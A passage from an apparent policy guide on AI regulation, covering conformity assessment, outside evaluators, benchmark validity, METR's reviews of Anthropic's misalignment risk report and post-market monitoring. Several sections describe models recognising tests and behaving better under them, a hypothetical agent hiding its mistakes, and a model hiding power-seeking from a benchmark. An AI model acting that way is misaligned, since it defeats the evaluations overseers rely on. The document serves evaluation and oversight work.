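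| Changes to the framework | Log of changes to the AI Office | Material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Document for each model | Model Report with full results and samples | Published report with summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Updates for an unchanged model | None required on a fixed schedule | None |

The EU's approach gives the regulator better evidence than California's does, but it gives the public less. A journalist can read Alder's Californian framework and compare it with what the company did, but only the AI Office can check the test results behind the decision. A company covered by both sets of rules can use the same assessment for both documents, as long as its public claims match what it told the Office.

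As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little. If Alder writes that it "will not release" a model above a certain score, releasing one would break that promise, whereas a statement that it "may consider" a delay would be hard to break.

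### Can companies set their own limits?

The main objection to this system is that Alder chooses the tiers, the tests and the margin, and then decides whether it has passed. A company under commercial pressure can change any of them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

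The wider results also support the objection. The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The scores are limited because they cover what companies promised rather than what they did, and the benchmark came from industries with decades more experience, such as aviation. They also predate enforcement of the Code's rules, and Anthropic has since replaced its framework, which scored highest.

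Defenders of the system reply that the AI Act does not let companies set any limit they like. Alder must justify its limits to the AI Office, which can reject the justification, and the Commission can then require more safeguards or restrict the model. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

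Letting companies propose the limits is also practical, because they know their models best and a fixed score in the law would soon be out of date as models and tests changed.

The reply is only partly convincing. Alder does not need the Office's approval before release, so a rejection may come after millions of people have started using the model. The Office also has few staff to examine each justification and no legal definition of acceptable risk to judge it by.

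Unlike outsiders, the Office has access to every signatory's full Framework. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practices among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median. The Office could start from the strictest credible tier and margin among the signatories and require any company with a looser limit to explain the difference. Alder would still set its own limits, but if it chose a 5.5-point margin when a competitor with similar tests needed 8, it would have to explain why.

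## Using outside evaluators, standards and conformity assessment as proof

So far, Alder and Birch have tested their own products, and regulators do not have to accept their conclusions. Some forms of proof carry legal weight, but others are only evidence that a regulator may find unconvincing.

| Route | Who judges the product | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own statement | The company | Evidence only, although most listed high-risk uses need a signed declaration based on the company's own assessment |
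| The Code | The company, but the AI Office can disagree | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
| Harmonised standard | The company, against a published text | Presumption of compliance with the requirements the standard covers |
| Notified body's certificate | An outside body approved by a national authority | Compulsory for some high-risk systems; authorities can still challenge the product |
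| Outside evaluator's report | The evaluator | Evidence only, though the Code requires outside evaluation of most systemic-risk models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor, who judges the company's management | No presumption under the AI Act |
| China's assessment and filing | The company, then the regulator | In practice, necessary before a public launch |

### Presumption of conformity

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authority. Without it, Birch must convince the authority that its hiring tool is robust enough. If Birch has followed a harmonised standard on robustness, the authority assumes the tool complies and must show why it doesn't in order to challenge it.

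A standard gains this effect in two stages. The European standards bodies first write and publish it at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard before it is cited gets no presumption of conformity.

The presumption also applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. If a standard covered garbled input but not feedback loops, Birch would have to prove by other means that its tool guards against feedback loops.

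Cited standards therefore determine much of what the Act means in practice, although private organisations write them. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her office had also questioned the Commission about how inclusive the process is. An applicant whom Birch's tool rejects has a stake in how a standard measures bias, but probably doesn't know that a committee is deciding it.

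### How Birch assesses its own tool

Birch must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the tool. Buscemi and colleagues identify two main procedures under the Act: internal control (Annex VI) and assessment by a notified body (Annex VII). Hiring tools go through internal control under Article 43, so Birch doesn't need outside approval for its tool.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers may use internal control only if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they need a notified body. AI systems that are safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, go through the product's existing procedure, with the AI requirements added.

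Birch starts with the technical file. Under Annex IV, the file describes the tool's purpose, design, data, human oversight and known limits, and contains test reports dated and signed by the person responsible. Birch would add its bias check on 200 applicants and its tests with new CV layouts, including the runs that went badly.

The company also needs a quality management system, which is a written set of rules for who does what. Article 17 requires it to cover design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and record-keeping, among other things. For example, a working system specifies who at Birch receives the notice when Alder updates its model, which tests that person must rerun, and who has the authority to keep the update from customers until the results are in.

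Under internal control, Birch then verifies that its quality system meets Article 17 and that the technical file shows the tool complies. It must also verify that how it designed and monitors the tool matches the file. Companies can easily neglect this last check. If the file says two recruiters label every application but the payroll shows only one on the project, Birch has to correct the file and probably the labels.

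A notified body audits the quality system, examines the technical file and the datasets, and can demand more tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model.

Birch finishes by signing an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. It keeps the declaration and the technical file for ten years after the tool goes on sale. It also registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which appears on toys and kettles too. Buyers should know that Birch awards itself this marking for its hiring tool.

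A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a tool keeps learning after sale, changes that Birch planned and described in the original file do not count as substantial modifications.

A reviewer can learn a good deal by comparing the dates in the file. If Birch signed the declaration in March and the only bias test is from April, Birch declared the tool compliant before it knew whether it was.

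The Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards assess the product itself, and some manufacturers had hoped that this internal control would exempt them from the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft of May 2026, an AI system used as a safety component in toys or machinery remains high-risk even if the manufacturer chooses internal control.

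### Which standards are ready

By early December 2026, companies could rely on only one harmonised standard under the Act.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026; presumption for Article 17 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; sent out for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation, not cited |
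| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; in public enquiry since 7 May 2026 |

The risk management entry comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The standards on data quality and bias, which matter most to Birch, are not ready either.

The first standard has a much smaller legal effect than CEN-CENELEC suggested when it wrote in its announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that "This standard changes everything." Arthur Cox explains that a provider that implements the standard gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Birch would gain no presumption about its data or the tool's resistance to errors, and it could follow every procedure in the standard and still sell a biased tool.

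The timing of the first standard, EN 18286, helps to estimate when others might arrive. According to the database Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it 94 days later. The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission again takes 94 days, it will cite the standard in mid-April, less than eight months before Birch's duties begin. That estimate may be optimistic, because the draft entered its enquiry more than eight months after the due date in the same entry.

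Birch cannot wait for the standards, because its December 2027 deadline is fixed. Legal 500 warns companies not to plan on another extension.

If Birch has not applied a harmonised standard, Annex IV requires a detailed description of what it did instead. For input errors, Birch might record that it converted 500 old CVs to new layouts, set a limit of 10 on how many could move on or off the shortlist, and found that 7 did. Birch would have to justify the limit because no standard sets one. It can use measures from the draft standards, but should note which version it used in case the final text differs.

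Makers of biometric systems face a bigger problem because, until the Commission cites the relevant standards, they have none to apply in full and must find a notified body while countries are still approving those bodies. If the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

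Customers may ask Birch for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Before awarding one, an auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses its risks, reviews its performance and corrects problems. Certificates normally last three years, with annual audits in between.

The certificate is useful evidence that an outsider has examined how the company works. Birch could also reuse many of the same records for the quality system that Article 17 requires.

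However, the certificate does not show that a particular product complies with the AI Act, and the Commission has not cited the standard. Buscemi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for management processes but contains no verification procedures specific to the Act. An auditor might confirm that Birch has a procedure for bias checks and followed it last year, without recalculating any selection rates.

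The company also chooses what the certificate covers. If the scope is "internal software at the Munich office", the audit may not have included the hiring tool. A reviewer should read the scope first, then ask for the test results.

### When Alder needs an outside evaluator

Alder has no harmonised standard to follow for its model. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, notes that the European committee's work mainly covers high-risk systems and calls the Code a bridge until standards arrive. Under the Code, Alder must have independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, as well as testing it itself.

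Appendix 3.5, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, lets Alder assess a risk without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The second is if Alder searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The appendix's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. Alder must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies.

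This second exception resembles one that the think tank interface proposed to the Code's drafters. Its *Position Statement* recommended outside assessment by default unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but a company could abuse it. If Alder offered a tiny fee and demanded a veto over the findings, it could expect few applicants. A reviewer should ask for the text of the call, the terms offered and the reason for each rejection.

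If Alder's search for an outside evaluator fails, it must also take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Later testers of Alder's earlier models scored up to 8 points higher on the cyber challenges than Alder had. Without an outside test of the new model, Alder has no good argument for an uncertainty allowance below 8 points.

Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information if they need access to it. In return, Alder has to give them adequate resources for the risk and the method:

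- access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's reasoning, raw outputs and internal activations
- information such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results
- as much time as Alder's own testers should get
- computing power and engineering support

An outside team's results can depend heavily on how much access it gets. Suppose a team tries Alder's 100 cyber challenges on the public chatbot and solves 12, because filters block many of the attempts. With the least-protected version, the same team solves 44. Alder's own testers solved 38, so the team has found that Alder underestimated its model. Limited information can also make a model look more capable than it is. If several solutions were in the training data, the model may have memorized them, and the team cannot check this unless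 Alder lets it search the data.

Alder may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission, because it could use them to train the next version to pass the same test.

Deeper access makes theft or leaks more likely, so Alder has a legitimate reason to set some limits. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) explores ways to let outsiders examine more than a model's answers while keeping the model secure. Alder could have the outside team work on Alder's own computers, without any way to copy the model's parameters. The Code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the parameters.

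If the search takes four weeks, contracts and background checks three, testing four, and fixes and retests two, Alder has to start 13 weeks before release. Opening a call a month before launch would not really count as an "early" effort.

### Who counts as independent?

Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

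A fee does not necessarily make an evaluator financially dependent. An evaluator that earns €4 million a year can afford to publish bad news and lose Alder as a client if Alder pays it €200,000, but probably not if Alder pays it €2.4 million, or 60% of its income. The Code does not specify where between these two cases dependence begins.

The AI Office is trying to make such judgements more consistent. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It had chosen the organisations for their experience of evaluating models or their work on AI governance. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the participants responded positively overall but raised questions and concerns, suggested clarifications to the scoring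 system and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its answers on 21 October and may revise them as the field develops.

These requirements apply to evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations. Alder should therefore use the October report to choose an evaluator and record how the evaluator meets each criterion, but it cannot treat a good score as approval of the evaluator's findings.

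In September 2026, executives of six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed a document that includes a looser, voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Meta, which has not signed the Code, has therefore accepted some form of outside review. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators have to manage conflicts of interest and deal with companies that hold most of the power.

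### Embedded evaluation

An outside team that arrives four weeks before launch sees a nearly finished model and whatever records Alder hands over. If Alder ran its cyber test six times and reported only the lowest score, the team would have no reason to suspect there were five other results.

Embedded evaluation is an attempt to solve this problem. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An embedded evaluator could find all six results in the logs and ask the engineers why they kept only one. The evaluator could also examine models that Alder uses internally and never releases.

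Several groups have already made proposals. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has published a white paper on embedded assessments, and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, a set of principles. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has set out minimum conditions in a public letter. The Commission cites the Apollo principles and the Forum's conditions as examples of what applicants could cover in a submission.

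Much about how outside evaluators should work is unsettled. The workshop's questions include whether evaluators should see training data and incident records and get advance notice of new training methods, whether they should be present continuously or visit periodically, and who resolves a dispute when evaluators want to widen the investigation. The AI Office also asks how to judge an evaluator whose best work is covered by confidentiality agreements.

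Embedded evaluators may lose their independence. After a year of working alongside Alder's staff, they may start to see problems as the staff do, or soften a finding to keep their access. The AI Office suggests rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which could, for example, stop an evaluator from taking a job at Alder straight afterwards.

The right to publish probably matters more than either, because it still applies when Alder refuses a request or ends the arrangement early. The contract could give Alder a fixed time to remove trade secrets and details useful to attackers, but not conclusions. The published report would then include what access Alder refused and whether the removed passages affect the findings, two of the options on the workshop's agenda.

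Short outside tests are still useful alongside embedded evaluators, because a team that has never met Alder's engineers is more likely to try an attack that none of them thought of.

### Who should pay for the tests?

A public institute avoids the problem of fees and may have access to classified information about weapons or hackers. But it cannot test everything, and it may depend on the companies' cooperation. The Code's drafters point out, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, that the UK's AISI has no regulation to enforce. So a company could decline its request for the least-protected version of a model.

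The number of paid evaluators can grow with demand, although Christoph describes the pool of qualified ones as small. If ten providers each release two new models a year, and each model must be tested for the Code's four compulsory risks, the Code would require roughly 80 evaluations a year. At 20 working days each, they would take 1,600 team-days, or a little over seven teams working 220 days a year. The real number would be higher, since teams also have to design tests and few can cover both biology and cyberattacks. Even so, the required short tests seem feasible. Embedding a team at each of the ten providers all year would take at least ten more teams.

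A sensible compromise would be for Alder to pay its evaluator but choose only from those that meet a public minimum standard for skill and independence. interface recommended that the AI Office set up an accreditation scheme, and Christoph proposes one that a new evaluator could complete within six months. Public institutes could then focus on the most dangerous risks and recheck a sample of the paid evaluators' work.

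Christoph also wants every evaluation summary to state the model version, the evaluators' access, their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the statistical tests they used and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Canada or Singapore could then decide whether to accept Alder's European results or order new tests. AISI has described shared guidance among public institutes that should also make evaluations easier to compare.

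### China's filing before launch

China is the clearest case of a regulator examining a service before the public can use it. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, most public chatbots in practice need both a security assessment and a filing.

The company first tests its service against the national standard, or hires someone else to do so, using the data samples and question banks described earlier. It sends the test report to its provincial cyberspace office, with supporting material such as its test questions and blocked keyword list. Officials can test the service with their own questions and send the application back for changes. If the national Cyberspace Administration accepts the application, the service appears on a public list. A product that only calls a model already on the list usually goes through a shorter local registration. Companies should confirm the current steps with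 the provincial office.

This is legally a filing, but it works much like a licence. Its advantage over the European system is that officials can try the service themselves before launch, so a company that invents its test results runs a real risk of being caught. But the process focuses on prohibited content, and a chatbot that handles political questions as the authorities wish may still help a skilled attacker break into a hospital network. The filing has no legal effect in the EU, and the CE marking has none in China.

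### One certificate or continuing review

A certificate from a notified body can last four years for a listed use. During that time, the maker of a face-recognition system might retrain it every year, and its cameras and users will change. The notified body audits the quality system periodically, and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but many smaller changes can add up without any one being substantial.

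Continuing review catches more of these changes, but it costs more and gives the company less certainty. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool needs to know on the day of purchase whether it may use it, and it can't know that while the tool is still under review.

Management systems change slowly, so a certificate with yearly audits suits them fairly well. A model's behaviour can change with one update, so evidence about it should expire sooner. An outside report on Alder's model should give the exact version and safeguards tested, and list the changes that would make the result out of date, such as new tools or a weaker filter. If the version Alder sells no longer matches the one tested, Alder needs to repeat the affected tests or show why the old results still apply.

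## Judging whether an evaluation supports the claim made from it

Even a careful test by an independent evaluator supports some claims and not others. Suppose Alder reports that its model solved 38 of 100 cyber challenges. An accurate record is enough to support that statement. The claim that the model cannot reliably break into a company's network also requires challenges that resemble real networks and testers who tried hard to get the model to succeed. The claim that the risk is acceptable requires further evidence about attackers, safeguards and harm. A reviewer should therefore start by writing down exactly what Alder claims.

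The Code requires rigorous evaluations before release, and its glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, divides rigour into three parts. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, without methodological flaws that could undermine them. External validity means that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them. Light checks during development don't have to meet this standard, so Alder should not cite them as if they did.

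### Does the test measure the risk named?

A multiple-choice exam on network security can be accurate and easy to repeat, but it measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A test has this problem when its title matches the risk better than its questions do. To check for it, a reviewer can read 20 randomly chosen questions and ask what result on each would indicate danger.

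In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. Five of the benchmarks appear in the public documents of leading AI companies. To check the AI model, human experts labelled 597 of the questions. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

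The team then grouped the questions under the Code's four compulsory risks:

| Risk | Questions | Share of total | What the questions mostly cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | False answers and bias; only 642 on persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful or unlawful behaviour in general; only 17 on CBRN abilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Unlawful behaviour in general; only 31 on cyberattacks |
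| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Alignment with human values, mainly through philosophy exam questions |

No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Even the 88% for manipulation is misleading, because the team counted any factual question as a test of false answers, and a model can get a history date wrong without manipulating anyone.

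The study shows that a company cannot prove compliance using only these six benchmarks, but not that companies leave the other risks untested. Prandi and colleagues' own survey of company documents lists a biosecurity test at OpenAI and Anthropic that was not among the six, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential evaluations.

Better-targeted tests already existed in 2025. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says cybersecurity benchmarks are quite mature but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Newer work includes EU-Agent-Bench, which tests whether AI agents break EU law in invented scenarios, and an index built around the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess.

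### How a score becomes a grade

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Most items are harmful requests, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

The team first gives each model the original item, but excludes the result from the grade because the model may have seen the item in training. It then varies the wording, formality and framing, and asks the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, it places the request in a realistic work setting, with instructions, documents and pressure to finish a task.

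Users can view the results as an average or as a worst case, which counts only each item's lowest score across the altered versions. Suppose a model refuses a request in the work setting and in three of the four variations, but complies in the fourth. The work setting scores 100 and the variations average 75, so the item's average is 87.5, while its worst case is 0.

The choice can change a grade completely. The grades below are those the dashboard gives to similar scores:

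| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 (A) | 73.2 (B) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 (B) | 50.3 (C) |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 (B) | 49.3 (C) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 (B) | 35.8 (D+) |

The last three models are practically tied on average, but Llama is much less consistent, and a persistent misuser would benefit from that.

A worst-case score also depends on how many versions of each prompt the testers try. If a model has an independent 10% chance of failing each version, its average score is 90%, but its worst-case score is about 59% with five versions (0.9^5) and 35% with ten. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions. They suit assessments of misuse, while an average is better for estimating how often ordinary users will get a bad answer.

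The dashboard also lets users include general capability. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight given to capability, the result is:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose a capable model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weaker one has *s* = 60 and *c* = 20. With no weight on capability, the capable model leads by 80 to 60. With *w* = 0.5, the capable model scores √(80 × 40) ≈ 57 and the weaker one scores √(60 × 80) ≈ 69. A company could therefore choose the weight that favours its model, so a reviewer should ask for the results at other weights.

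Coverage is still uneven. More than half of the benchmarks concern manipulation, and in one of those, the model has to name a country's role models. The loss-of-control grade is based on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power, so a model that wanted power could get full marks by hiding it.

Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as certifying safety or legal compliance. In their survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

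### Is the sample large enough?

The index has about 63 items per benchmark. If a model scores 80% on 63 items, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points between two models on one benchmark may be due to chance.

Small samples are especially misleading when a company claims to have found no effect. Suppose Alder gives 20 novices its model and 20 others only the internet, and the model really raises their chance of completing a task from 20% to 40%. A study this small has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, Alder would need about 80 people in each group. A report is flawed if it presents "no significant difference" as "no difference" without stating how large an effect the study could have missed.

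The sample used to check the marking matters too. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, marked many of the index's answers, although those companies' own models were among those tested and scored highest. The AI markers agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, which is reassuring, but that comparison covered only 96 answers, five of which concerned loss of control.

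A person also checked whether the altered requests still tested the original harm. For manipulation, 16 of 24 did, which is consistent with a true rate of about 47% to 82%. A low manipulation score may therefore be partly due to requests that no longer tested for manipulation.

### Had the model seen the questions?

A model trained on the test questions may be recalling the answers instead of reasoning. The Code suggests keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that test-makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data.

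Suppose the solutions to 20 of Alder's 100 cyber challenges were online before training. The model solved 18 of those 20 but only 20 of the other 80, or 25%. Its score of 38 then probably overstates its hacking ability. The same problem in a refusal test would instead make the model look safer than it is.

A reviewer can test for memorisation by rewording the questions and seeing whether the score changes much. On the index, no model's average differed by more than 3.5 points between the original items and the variations, so there is little sign that the models had merely memorised the wording. They could still have learned to recognise the type of request.

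An evaluation may not support the claim made from it if the model's score drops sharply when the test questions are reworded, or if the company never searched its training data for the test. The framework by Raza and colleagues discards any benchmark result with a contamination score of 0.40 or more, and records the ability being tested as unmeasured rather than as zero.

### Was its full ability drawn out?

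Even a good test gives too low a score if the testers make a weak effort, so the reviewer should read the failed attempts as well as the successes. Suppose that among Alder's 62 failures, the model refused nine challenges and the test software crashed during another five. If the model could have solved all 14, its score would be 52, above the threshold of 50 for stronger safeguards.

It also helps to know how the score changes with computing time. If the model solves 30 challenges with one hour of computing time each, 34 with two and 38 with four, the score is still rising, so 38 is a minimum for what the model can solve. A single score from one setting is not enough to establish the model's limit.

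### Does the result hold outside the test?

Alder should list how its practice networks differ from real ones. The practice networks may have no staff watching for intruders, which makes attacks easier, or they may lack the forgotten old computers found in many companies, which makes attacks harder. Without such a list, a report has not shown that its test scores support claims about the real world.

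Scores on the index can change substantially with the setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 69.0 on the variations but 51.5 in the work settings, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.0 to 90.7. Because scores can move in either direction, a reviewer cannot correct for the setting by taking a few points off every score.

A more elaborate test is not always more realistic. The AI model that wrote the index's work settings was instructed to leave out rules of conduct. Yet the one full example that Emmerson and colleagues print includes an instruction for the model under test to work without ethical constraints. If other settings contain similar lines, some of the drop may come from that instruction rather than from realism.

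AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found this with its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this behaviour may be more common than the company believes.

An agent may behave better when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in a test may not support a claim that it complies in use. Suppose Alder runs 1,000 scenarios in which its agent could hide a mistake, and the agent does so in ten, or 1%. The agent mentions a test in its written reasoning in 600 of the scenarios, and it hides a mistake in one of those. In the other 400 it hides nine, or 2.25%. The higher rate is probably the better guide to real use, but even that could be too low if the agent recognised some tests without writing it down. Alder should report both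 rates and compare them with records of real use. If it can't make that comparison, it should limit its claim to behaviour under test.

### Can others repeat it?

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact model version, the questions, the software, the number of attempts and the marking rules, because small choices can change the score. On a multiple-choice question, for example, testers can either have the model write its answer or check which option it assigns the highest probability. Raza and colleagues note that the same model can score differently under the two methods.

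The Code suggests showing that an evaluation is reproducible by having an independent team repeat it successfully, or by securely giving the AI Office the data, code and documentation. Secure sharing also protects the test, since published questions may end up in the next model's training data. Alder could publish a few examples and give the full set only to the Office.

Alder must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. It should keep the model version it tested too, because the description is of limited use without it. The records have failed if nobody outside the original team can reproduce a score, or if the tested model no longer exists. But a reproducible result can still be wrong, because a badly chosen test will give the same misleading score every time.

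### Should benchmarks decide which models the law covers?

Benchmarks could also help decide which models count as systemic-risk models. At present the AI Act mainly uses training compute. In a study for the JRC, Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" that would consider both a model's general capabilities and any harmful tendencies found by safety benchmarks.

To limit the cost, all general-purpose models would first undergo cheap capability tests and a check for signs of manipulation and loss of control. Those above a set threshold, or meant for high-risk uses, would then undergo more thorough tests for specific risks such as cyberattacks. Experts would update the tests and thresholds regularly, perhaps every six months. The study gives Vanschoren's opinion rather than the Commission's position, and it used the Code's third draft.

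The main advantage of safety benchmarks is that they could catch a dangerous model with modest general abilities, such as a small one distilled from a leading model. The main difficulty is that Vanschoren does not make clear whether a model would need to meet both triggers or only one. If it needed both, a very capable model could avoid the duties by refusing every request in the test, and those refusals might disappear after a little fine-tuning. The Commission already rejects safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category, so it would be consistent, and safer, to use safety benchmarks only to add models to that category.

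### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a long report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The Japanese outlet ITmedia reported that the company had raised its rating from "very low" in February. Anthropic's report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company, and its argument rested on eight claims. These included that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment had been missed.

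Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

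That doubt affects how long the conclusion holds. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the argument weakens with each more capable model. If the argument had rested mainly on the safeguards and training, Anthropic could have reused more of it for the next model.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples weakened Anthropic's case because they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested.

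The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the underlying data. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments, but none altered a conclusion.

METR had much more access, including to extensive data that Anthropic had not made public, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewed section dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

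In both cases, the overall verdict of "low risk" was probably right, but an important part of the argument for it was in doubt. A reviewer who checks only whether the verdict is correct would miss this.

### In defence of imperfect tests

Few evaluations would pass every check. A flawed test can still show that a danger exists, but it cannot show that one is absent. If Alder's model breaks into a realistic practice network without help, it has that ability, even if the test was short and the sample small.

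Positive results still need checking, because the model may have memorised the solution or a marker may have mistaken a convincing but useless answer for a dangerous one. A reviewer can usually settle this by examining the successful attempt. Negative results are harder to check because nobody can examine the attempts that the testers did not make.

A regulator should therefore accept weaker evidence for adding safeguards than for leaving them out. One confirmed break-in could be enough to require them. To leave them out, Alder should have to provide several kinds of evidence that do not share the same weakness, such as results from expert attacks and realistic tasks, and records of actual use.

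A drawback of this approach is that a company that tests thoroughly finds more dangers, and so faces more duties, than a rival that barely tests. The AI Office can reduce this incentive to test less by comparing companies' effort as well as their results. If Alder spent 20 days testing and found a weakness, while a competitor spent two and found none, the competitor has the weaker case.

Tests also leave a record that others can examine and dispute, unlike a bare assertion that a model is safe. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

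## Monitoring misuse after release

Post-market monitoring means gathering information on how a model behaves, and how people use it, after release. Alder's tests before release cover very few conversations compared with real use. If a weakness appears once in a million conversations, 30,000 test attempts have a 97% chance of missing it. On a service with 10 million daily conversations, the same weakness would appear about ten times a day.

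### What can change after release

A model can become more dangerous without retraining. A customer might connect it to laboratory equipment, its provider might let it run code, or somebody might post a new jailbreak on a forum. Under Measure 7.6 in the European Commission's text of the Code, new tools, new uses and extra computing power per answer can be reasons to reopen the risk assessment. So can better evaluation methods, because they may show that the original tests were too weak.

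Suppose a customer builds software that helps Alder's model solve 55 of the 100 cyber challenges, compared with 38 in Alder's own tests. Alder stated in its Model Report that its reasons for release would no longer hold if the raw score passed 50%. Alder therefore has to reassess the model, but it can learn that the customer's software exists only through monitoring.

### What Measure 3.5 requires

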